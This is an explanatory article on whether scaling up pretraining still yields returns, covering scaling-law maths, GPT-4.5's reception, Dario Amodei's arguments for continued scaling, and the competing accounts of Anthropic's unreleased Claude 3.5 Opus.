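# Anthropic's leaders on whether scaling up pretraining still pays

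## Scaling laws and what counts as a return on compute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for about ten years that AI models keep improving as developers give them more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In November 2024, press reports called that claim into question. According to *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, Bloomberg and The Information wrote that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and that Anthropic's biggest planned model was late. Some readers concluded that scaling had hit a wall, meaning that more of it would bring little or no useful gain. Whether scaling had hit a wall depends a good deal on what one counts as a gain.

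### Pretraining, loss and the RL stage

Pretraining is the first of two broad stages in training a large language model. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. After "The capital of France is", for instance, it should put most of its probability on "Paris". Pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Lower loss means better prediction, so a model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, while a model that gives it nine tenths has a loss of 0.11. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

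In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the developer rewards the pretrained model for good answers or completed tasks. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't measure what the RL stage adds.

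### The law already contains diminishing returns

The same Kaplan led the work that gave the field its best-known scaling law, a measured regularity by which loss falls smoothly as model size, data and compute grow. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the ten authors. For a run that splits its compute *C* sensibly and has enough data, they found

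$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant. The exponent is tiny, and it is worth working through what that means. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, roughly a million. Start at a loss of 3.0 and the first tenfold increase brings it to 2.67, the next to 2.38, the next to 2.12. Each step buys a little less than the one before and costs ten times as much. The paper states outright that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale", and still concludes that larger models will keep performing better.

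As written, the formula sends loss toward zero, which can't be right, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted an equation with a floor to more than 400 models:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the error that even an ideal predictor would make because language is partly random.

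An improvement looks larger when it is measured against the loss above the floor instead of the total loss. For Chinchilla, the model that the same team trained to test its result (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), the equation gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, lowers that to about 1.86. This cuts the total loss by less than 4%, but it cuts the part that training can remove by 29%. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that a small reduction in it could bring a large improvement in quality.

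The numbers in both papers are dated, though the general form, a curve that flattens toward a floor, is still in use. The constants depend on the dataset and on how text is split into tokens, and training runs have since grown enormously. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another. The 2020 paper estimated that its own equations would start to contradict each other at about a trillion parameters, because they had data growing much more slowly than model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in step, which removes the contradiction.

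Saying that returns are diminishing is different from saying that the scaling law has failed. The law fails if a large run ends with a higher loss than researchers would extrapolate from smaller runs. A small improvement from a large run may be exactly what the law predicts. Part of the confusion probably comes from charts. As Wolfe points out in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, researchers usually plot these curves on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, but the same curve flattens on ordinary axes.

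The compute law holds only while neither data nor model size is the bottleneck. If developers ran out of training text, loss would depart from the compute curve without contradicting the law. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and pointed to the finite supply of text, citing an estimate of around 300 trillion tokens in the world, against about 15 trillion used to train leading models. On those figures, though, developers could still increase training data about twentyfold, which would take about 400 times the compute if model size grew in proportion.

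### Three things a return can be

A return on compute can mean that the loss falls, that the model gets better at tasks people care about, or that the larger model is worth what it costs to train and run. These are easy to confuse, but they don't always occur together.

The 2020 paper left open whether improvements in loss would carry over to useful tasks. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where this connection weakens, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they checked how closely the score tracked pretraining compute. When the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, about 90% of the questions in one science benchmark correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75). When they counted only the probability assigned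 to the listed options, the share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

A larger model can have a lower loss on the correct answer and still get a multiple-choice question wrong, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 20% and the most probable wrong option 10%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model has the lower loss on the correct answer, but only the smaller model gets the question right.

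Average accuracy across a benchmark is easier to predict than accuracy on a single question. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025), reports 130 experiments in which benchmark accuracy followed a simple law in training compute, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. Fitted to the smaller runs, the law predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times the compute with an average error of about two percentage points. This is good evidence that ability follows compute when nothing else changes. But the largest runs used roughly 4 × 10²² operations, about a fourteenth of what DeepMind used to train its Gopher model in 2021, and developers of commercial models change much more than compute. The best evidence from a frontier model covers only one coding benchmark, on which OpenAI predicted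 GPT-4's pass rate from runs with a thousandth of the compute, as Wolfe describes.

A model's ability can also rise while its pretraining loss barely changes. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), recounting a post by Kaplan, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a similar public index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them to do this largely through RL. Judging pretraining by benchmark progress alone therefore credits it with gains that came from elsewhere.

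Larger models also cost more to run, because they need more computation for every token they write. In late 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it said beat Opus on a number of benchmarks. Understanding AI observes that a lab has little reason to sell a large model if it can move most of that model's ability into a smaller one. Hoffmann and colleagues' result is often summarized as a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, but that ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheap to run. They accept a higher loss than they could have reached with the same training budget.

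### More compute, or better use of it

Even a real fall in loss may not come from extra compute. The clearest example is Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It did better on almost every benchmark and took much less compute to run. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. By the fitted equation, a model half Chinchilla's size with half its data would have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. Amodei calls this kind of improvement a compute multiplier.

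In practice, the sources of such a gain are hard to separate. The Chinchilla team also switched to a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. In a side experiment on a smaller model, these changes helped on their own. Data quality matters too, and companies rarely disclose it.

The claim that pretraining still yields gains and the claim that those gains come from more compute per training run therefore need separate evidence. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 paper, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and that people tend to overestimate the figure.

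### GPT-4.5

Critics of scaling have a favorite example in GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and which was its largest model at the time. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people assumed that a much larger and dramatically more capable successor would follow within a couple of years. Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet* reports that earlier generations had brought massive jumps in performance, and that some in the industry treated the new model, code-named Orion, as a bellwether for scaling.

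The researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. "Everything is a little bit better", he wrote, though not in ways that were easy to point to. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quotes these notes and adds that when Karpathy polled readers on pairs of answers, they preferred those of the older GPT-4o in four rounds out of five. OpenAI's own testers leaned the other way, choosing GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o 57% to 63% of the time depending on the type of request. The benchmark results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) set it beside GPT-4o and beside o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

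| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

These are clear gains in ability over GPT-4o, and the gain in factual knowledge is large. But GPT-4.5 compared badly with the model in the last column, a small one with heavy RL training, which won easily in mathematics and software repair, the areas people were watching most closely. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the first version of GPT-4.5's system card (its safety and testing report) that it "is not a frontier model" and that it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI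 dropped the "frontier" sentence from an updated card (Interconnects, *GPT-4.5*).

None of this measures the return on a tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4o had later improvements in method that GPT-4 lacked, so comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o understates the gain over GPT-4. But GPT-4.5 also had improvements in architecture and optimization, which make the return on compute look larger than it was. Tenfold was also a modest step for this series, since GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI published no loss figure at launch. oaoage reports that Kaplan, in a later post, put GPT-4.5's loss below that of o3, a reasoning model with a higher index score.

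Much of the complaint was about cost. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* called the model "expensive, slow, and outdated". Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and Willison waited 112 seconds for GPT-4.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much smaller model, beat GPT-4.5 in many areas, and The Decoder thought better training data was a likely reason. Axios wrote in *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) that pretraining "has begun to offer diminishing returns", while OpenAI's Mark Chen maintained that the model showed scaling had not reached its limits. Both can be true, because a model can improve as much as scaling laws predict and still be a poor buy next to a cheaper one. OpenAI seems to have had its own doubts about whether GPT-4.5 was worth the cost. Its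 launch post left open whether the company would keep offering the model to developers, given the computing power it also needed to build future models.

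## Amodei's argument that scaling will continue

Amodei gave his fullest public case for scaling in November 2024, the month of the press reports, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He wasn't presenting a formal argument, but the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* yields one with six premises:

1. AI models have improved with scale ever since he first tried it, on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu in 2014.
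2. Critics have named one limit after another, and each has given way.
3. Language has a long tail of ever rarer patterns, and larger networks pick up more of them.
4. Nothing caps this process below human ability.
5. Synthetic data (training data that a model produces) and RL will make up for a shortage of human text.
6. Companies will pay for it. Models cost about $1 billion in 2024 and may cost more than $10 billion in 2026, and by 2027 companies hope to build $100 billion clusters (groups of linked chips for training and running models).

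Amodei said that if the trend continued, models would pass the best human professionals within a few years, and that extending the curve put this in 2026 or 2027. He granted that models might stop getting better for reasons nobody understood, and that there were still possible worlds where reaching that goal took more than a hundred years. As evidence that the next two years would resemble the last ten, he said, "We have nothing but inductive inference".

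### Ten years of improvement

Amodei was new to speech recognition when he joined Andrew Ng's team at Baidu. He made the networks larger, gave them more data and trained them for longer, and they kept getting better. He admits that he didn't measure this precisely. Precise measurements came in 2020 with the scaling law for language, and later that year he and his colleagues found the same kind of curve for images, video and mathematics. The ten-year record is therefore about five years of impressions followed by five of measurement. The measured part is better evidence, mainly because it covers such a wide range of compute. Kaplan (2025) said in a June talk, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, that a trend that holds over many orders of magnitude will probably continue for a long time.

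One difficulty for this premise is that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Amodei named as perhaps the first to see the pattern, said around the same time that gains from pretraining had leveled off. The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* calls him perhaps the most influential proponent of the scaling hypothesis, the forecast that continued scaling will bring broad and eventually human-level ability. CFG's *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* replies that pretraining is only one part of development and that the other parts were advancing quickly. That is a good defense of AI progress in general, but it does not support the claim that scaling up pretraining is still worthwhile.

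Amodei's list of past objections to scaling has a similar weakness. He recalled Noam Chomsky's argument that a model could learn syntax but not meaning, and then the claim that it could manage a sentence but not a paragraph. By 2024 the doubts were that data would run out and that models couldn't reason. Each time, he said, either researchers found a way around the obstacle or scaling itself overcame it. But when a new method overcomes an obstacle, that isn't evidence that scale alone would have done so.

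In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Mashable (2026) quotes him and argues that later events proved him right, especially the disappointment over GPT-5. As a forecast that AI would stall, his warning has held up poorly. Models were already making progress on unsolved mathematical problems by January 2026, as Amodei noted in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Marcus was closer to right about method, since models became good at reasoning largely after developers added RL for that purpose.

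### Why larger models might keep improving

Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist, draws his explanation from physics. Electrical noise in a resistor contains fluctuations of many sizes, and their strength falls off smoothly from one scale to the next. He suspects that language is similar, though he called this "pure speculation". In his account, a tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb, a somewhat larger one learns which verb makes sense, and an even larger one can keep a paragraph coherent.

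As a toy example, suppose language has a million patterns, and the *k*th most common appears 1/*k* as often as the most common. A network that has learned the top thousand covers 52% of all occurrences. Learning the top ten thousand raises that to 68%, and the top hundred thousand to 84%. Each tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points. The long tail would therefore explain both why improvement is smooth and why each step requires a much larger increase in scale than the last.

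It wouldn't explain why the rarer patterns matter. They might be trivia or the expert knowledge that makes a model useful. Strange Loop Canon's *Is AI hitting a wall* complained that loss kept falling while observers saw too little effect.

Amodei said he had a strong instinct that the ceiling is at human level or above, because humans can learn these patterns. He thought that how far above probably depends on the subject. He saw plenty of room in biology, where each specialist understands only a small part of the field, and perhaps little in settling human conflicts. But the existence of humans shows only that some kind of learner can reach human level, not that a network trained this way can.

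In the February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on this with an objection he loosely attributed to Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL. The objection was that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and custom-built practice environments to learn Excel, so developers may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei granted that there was "a genuine puzzle", since models train on trillions of tokens and no person sees trillions of words. He answered that a model starts from random numbers, whereas evolution has already shaped the human brain, so pretraining belongs somewhere between evolution and individual learning. The analogy weakens the objection about inefficiency, but it doesn't show that this method of training can reach human-level ability.

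### Data and money

Amodei thought a shortage of data probably wouldn't limit scaling, but that it could. The internet might hold hundreds of trillions of words, with much of the text repetitive or written for search engines. His example of a way around this was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at the board game Go purely by playing against itself. But most writing lacks the exact rules and undisputed winner that Go has.

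Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from late 2024, is an early test of training on synthetic text. Microsoft generated about 400 billion tokens for the model, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2024). Phi-4 scored 56.1% on the science test GPQA, ahead of GPT-4o's 50.6%, but it also made up facts more often, which Clark attributed mostly to its size. Phi-4 is good evidence that synthetic data can teach reasoning, but weaker evidence that it can replace the knowledge in human text.

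Kaplan hoped that other AI models could supervise training on tasks with no clear right answer and give detailed feedback along the way. In 2026 Amodei still told Patel that "the need for data is real". His remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

Amodei's dollar figures refer to different things. The $1 billion was a guess at what leading models cost, while the $100 billion was the price of a cluster, which a company can use for many training runs and for serving customers. The $1 billion was also rough, give or take a factor of three, and two months later Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

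Foundation Capital's *Has AI scaling hit a limit* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown asking whether anyone would train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. By 2026 Amodei was raising some of the same concerns about cost. He told Patel that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) contrasted his caution with the spending of larger technology companies. Amodei also pointed out that raising the share of compute spent on training from 50% to 70% allows a model only 1.4 times as large, so the extra money may do more good elsewhere. And because compute was growing about threefold a year, which no economy can match, he expected spending on each new model to level off eventually. He thinks the money will last long enough to reach very powerful AI, though not forever.

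### Compute multipliers

Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to matching American models at a much lower cost. To defend US limits on chip exports to China, he described three forces in AI development.

The first is the scaling law, which he illustrated with made-up numbers: a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. The second is the compute multiplier, a gain from better method like Chinchilla's. With a multiplier of 2, the model that solves 40% costs $5 million and not $10 million. His example amounts to

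$$\text{score} = 20 + 20\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{m \times \text{cost}}{\$1\text{ million}}\right)$$

where *m* is the multiplier and the score is in percent. Companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, he wrote, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms were worth a factor of 1.68 a year. He guessed that by 2025 the figure was about 4, allowing for faster progress and for better hardware and engineering.

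By the formula, a fourfold gain adds 12 points a year at constant cost. It compounds to a factor of ten in about 20 months, so a developer that never raised its budget would get the same improvement as if it had spent ten times as much. The scaling law can therefore hold while most of a year's improvement comes from better methods. Amodei replied that companies don't hold their budgets constant. Because smarter models are so valuable, he said, companies put the savings into training even better ones.

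Amodei used the same reasoning to argue that DeepSeek had changed little. If costs fall fourfold a year, and DeepSeek-V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier, it should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. He thought DeepSeek was on that trend at best.

### Whether RL changes the claim

The third force in Amodei's essay is a change in what developers scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they also began to scale RL, which greatly improved performance in mathematics, coding and similar reasoning. Spending on RL was still so low that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought "huge gains". He called this a "crossover point", where several companies could catch up quickly because all of them were still early in scaling RL.

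If scaling includes RL, "scaling continues" is a different claim from the one made in 2020. Clark came close to conceding this in December 2024, in an argument that critics of pretraining could accept almost entirely. He wrote in Import AI that the scaling wall was real "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He thought it was false in a larger sense, because OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, had shown that using more compute for RL and longer thinking brought large gains. However, o3's best-scoring version used 170 times as much compute to answer as a weaker-scoring one.

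In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described scaling laws as the observation that AI improves predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill "as we add more compute and training tasks". The 2020 law predicted loss and did not include training tasks. Lockwood, commenting on the essay, compares this change with Moore's law, the old trend in the number of transistors on a chip, which people have reinterpreted so that it still holds.

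Amodei's defense is that he never meant pretraining alone. He told Patel that in 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It listed seven things that matter, including compute, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training, and a goal for training that keeps working at larger scale. Predicting text is one such goal and RL supplies another. A commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, accepts that this is no rewriting of history. That seems fair to him, but a wider hypothesis is also easier to keep. What would count against it depends on the version:

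| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining loss keeps falling as the scaling law predicts | A large run ends well above the loss that smaller runs predicted, and engineers find no fault in it |
| More compute in pretraining and RL together keeps raising ability | Ten times the compute in both stages, with the same methods, brings almost no gain on new tasks |
| AI keeps improving | Years pass without progress, whatever developers try |

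Asked in June 2025 what would convince him that the scaling curve was changing, Kaplan said his first thought would be that "we've screwed up AI training in some way", perhaps through a bad architecture, a hidden bottleneck or a lack of numerical precision. Scaling had often looked broken over the previous five years, and each time the fault had been his team's. This is a sensible rule for an engineer, but it makes the scaling law hard to refute from inside a company, because a disappointing run is first treated as a mistake. To refute the law, several teams would probably have to look for a fault and fail to find one.

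### Statements from 2026

Amodei sounded more confident in 2026, though he kept some of his hedges. In January he dismissed recurring talk of "hitting a wall" and described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in ability, while allowing that it was "not certain" to continue. In February he told Patel that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains" and that RL scaled in the same way. Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for RL. Amodei pointed to other companies' results on mathematics contests, where scores rise with the logarithm of training time, and said Anthropic saw the same pattern on many kinds of task. Kaplan had given an older example, in which Andy Jones, working alone with perhaps a single GPU, found straight-line trends in the playing strength of models he trained on the board game Hex. These regularities are real, but board games and mathematics contests both have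 clear right answers.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, makes a stronger claim, that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows. Scaling laws don't predict this. Under the 2020 law, loss falls slowly as compute multiplies, and in Amodei's own 2025 example each tenfold increase in spending adds the same 20 points. Progress can look exponential when it is plotted against time, because compute has itself grown exponentially, or when it is measured by the length of task a model can complete.

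In 2025, an audience member asked Kaplan why, if scaling brings only linear gains, the length of tasks that models could finish was doubling about every seven months, as the evaluator METR had found. Kaplan said he didn't know, but guessed that long tasks depend on noticing and correcting one's own mistakes, and that a small improvement in this makes a large difference. For example, a model that makes a mistake it fails to repair on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If the rate falls to 0.5%, that length doubles to about 138 steps. The guess is plausible, but it explains the trend after the fact and isn't part of the scaling law.

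Among the other founders, Kaplan talks mostly about measured curves and expects steady improvement with each release. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reasons from public evidence of what AI systems can already do, and reluctantly gives a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a system could build its own successor without human help. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is the most guarded. In The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*, she recalls that each year the company expected the pace to slow and was wrong, and adds that it could be wrong about the future too. She also says that businesses may be slow to adopt models for "human reasons", even if the models keep improving.

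### The SWE-bench forecast

Amodei made one forecast on the Lex Fridman Podcast with both a number and a date. He said the best score on SWE-bench, a software-repair test, had been 3% or 4% at the start of 2024, and that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 50% ten months later. "I think in another year we'll probably be at 90%", he said, though he added that he didn't know. *Import AI 455* gives a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, eighteen months after the interview, so models passed 90% at most about six months later than he predicted.

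The forecast covers only ability at useful tasks, not pretraining loss or cost. RL also works especially well for coding, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Anthropic could have reached 90% without increasing pretraining compute.

### Anthropic's interest in the argument

Anthropic raises money on the belief that more compute will bring better models, so Amodei benefits when investors share that belief. Quartz described the warning in his January 2026 essay as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Is Growing Exponentially. His Own Researchers Disagree* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "The CEO is selling a narrative for fundraising." Amodei's case for export controls in the DeepSeek essay also depends on compute mattering.

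This motive is a good reason to discount claims that outsiders can't check, such as Amodei's remark to Patel, made without figures, that pretraining was still bringing gains. A company can also publish its good results and keep quiet about the bad ones. But the motive doesn't make the claim false, and it has little bearing on evidence that others can inspect. Amodei and Kaplan published the 2020 scaling law before they founded Anthropic, and anyone can look up a SWE-bench score. The risk Amodei describes in buying chips is that revenue arrives a year or two after the technology does, so his caution doesn't show that he privately doubts the argument.

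## The unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus and the Claude 4 models

Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model, in June 2024, and the press reported that November that it was delayed. Because Anthropic never released it, it became the main evidence for the claim that scaling had stopped producing worthwhile gains at Amodei's own company.

Anthropic has sold Claude in three sizes since March 2024, when it launched the Claude 3 family. Haiku is small, fast and cheap, Sonnet is in the middle, and Opus is the largest and most expensive. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said some customers want the most powerful model for writing code or for difficult analysis, while others need one quick enough to complete a line as a programmer types. He wanted each new generation to be more capable at about the same cost and speed. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so outsiders judge a model's size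 mostly by its price, which is a rough guide.

### From promise to silence

Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 model, the mid-sized Sonnet, in June 2024. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), it beat Claude 3 Opus on a wide range of tests, ran twice as fast and cost a fifth as much. In an internal test of fixing and extending real code, it solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic said it would release 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Opus "later this year". Because Sonnet already beat the old Opus, people expected a lot from 3.5 Opus.

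On 8 October, Anthropic's models page still listed 3.5 Opus as coming later in the year, but by 22 October the page no longer mentioned it. Willison (2024) compared the two versions and thought Anthropic might have canceled the model or delayed it indefinitely. Also on 22 October, Anthropic released an improved 3.5 Sonnet, which many users called Sonnet 3.6, and announced a 3.5 Haiku. Amodei said the smallest new model was "about as good as" the largest old one.

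In an interview released on 11 November, Fridman asked Amodei when 3.5 Opus would come out. Amodei wouldn't give a date, but said that, as far as he knew, the plan was "still to have a Claude 3.5 Opus". He had just explained why a model can take so long. Pretraining runs for months on tens of thousands of chips. The RL stage that follows is less of an exact science and "often takes effort to get it right". The model then goes through trials with early customers and safety tests inside and outside the company, and engineers prepare it to be served to customers. A problem at any of these stages, not only pretraining, could have delayed Opus.

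### What Bloomberg's sources said

Bloomberg's report, published on 13 November and republished by NDTV, covered three companies. OpenAI's Orion (later released as GPT-4.5) had missed the company's performance target and struggled with coding questions unlike those in its training. Three people said an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations.

Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that Anthropic was having difficulty developing 3.5 Opus. One said the trained model beat its predecessor on evaluations, but "not by as much as it should" given its size and the cost of building and running it.

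Everything Bloomberg reported about the model's performance therefore comes from one person, who gave no scores and didn't mention pretraining loss. The predecessor was presumably Claude 3 Opus. The phrase "as it should" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model fell below a curve extrapolated from smaller runs, which would be evidence against the scaling law. It could also mean that the improvement was too small to justify the expense. The mention of running costs at least partly supports the second reading, since scaling laws don't predict the cost of serving customers.

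The Decoder argued in *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* that the delay fit a wider trend, with no language model having made a major leap since GPT-4.

Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg on the substance and pointed to the podcast. A spokesperson said that removing the wording about Opus was a marketing decision to show only "available and benchmarked models". That explanation only partly fits the page, because Anthropic still listed 3.5 Haiku, which wasn't available on 22 October either. Anthropic had published benchmark results for Haiku but not for Opus, so the explanation makes sense if benchmarking was what mattered. It doesn't explain why Anthropic had no Opus results to show.

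### SemiAnalysis's account and Amodei's denial

A month later, Dylan Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) gave a very different account in *Scaling Laws*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that the model performed well and had scaled "appropriately". They dismissed reports to the contrary as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). They said Anthropic kept the model in-house and used it to improve the October version of 3.5 Sonnet.

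A large model can help train a smaller one in two ways. The first is by generating synthetic data. The developer has the large model attempt a problem many times, keeps the answers that pass a test, and trains the smaller model on them. The large model can also score the smaller model's answers during RL when no automatic test exists, and better scoring gives a better training signal. The smaller model becomes more capable but costs no more to run, which on this account is why Anthropic didn't sell Opus. Dylan Patel and colleagues offered no figures for 3.5 Opus and named no source.

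Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thought this account came closer to confirming Bloomberg's report than refuting it. In both accounts, Anthropic trained the model and then held it back, and only the reason differs. Lee argued that both reasons could be true. If the model had been dramatically better, he wrote, Anthropic would have released it at whatever price made it profitable. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for its most powerful version of o1, so it evidently believed some customers would pay a lot for a more capable model.

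In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei rejected rumors that a bigger model had helped produce 3.5 Sonnet, writing that Anthropic had not trained it "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial that 3.5 Opus had supplied synthetic data for Sonnet.

The denial is ambiguous because Anthropic had released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei said Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier, or roughly January to April 2024, which fits the June version. SemiAnalysis's claim was about the October version, so if Amodei meant only the June one, both statements can be true. But "in any way" is broad, and it would be odd to answer a rumor about one version by denying it about another. He may also have been dating only the pretraining,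 which the two versions could have shared. He had told Fridman that the October improvements came from both pretraining and later training, but oaoage's report of nearly equal pretraining loss for the two versions suggests that most of them came from the later training, which is also when a larger model would have helped.

Amodei didn't deny that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus, and he didn't say how well it had turned out. His closest comment was that AI companies use their spare chips partly to train larger models, some still unfinished and others that "needed more than one try to get right". He may have had 3.5 Opus in mind, but the remark is weak evidence of that, because he was writing about DeepSeek and American companies in general and named no model.

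### Four explanations for the missing model

The explanations in circulation lead to different expectations, and they bear on different kinds of return:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Return at issue |
|---|---|---|
| The run was disappointing | Loss or scores below what smaller runs predicted, with no fault to explain it | Loss, or ability at useful tasks |
| The run needed repair | A second attempt at a similar size does much better | None yet, since the first result reflects the fault |
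| The model was good but too costly to serve | Scores on trend, and a release once serving is cheaper or customers will pay more | Whether the model is worth its cost |
| Anthropic kept the model for internal use | Smaller models improve sharply at the same price | Ability, but in a different model |

These can overlap. A model can be somewhat disappointing, expensive to serve and still useful for training another one.

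Only the first explanation would count against the scaling law, and the only public evidence for it is a single source in Bloomberg's report. The case for a repair rests mostly on Amodei's remark about second tries. He had also told Fridman that models had sometimes seemed to level off because of numerical problems, and that they improved again once engineers found the cause. Anthropic's release of a larger model the following May is consistent with a successful repair, but also with the other explanations, since a new Opus would be expected sooner or later under those too. Nobody outside the company knows whether that model was a second attempt at the same design.

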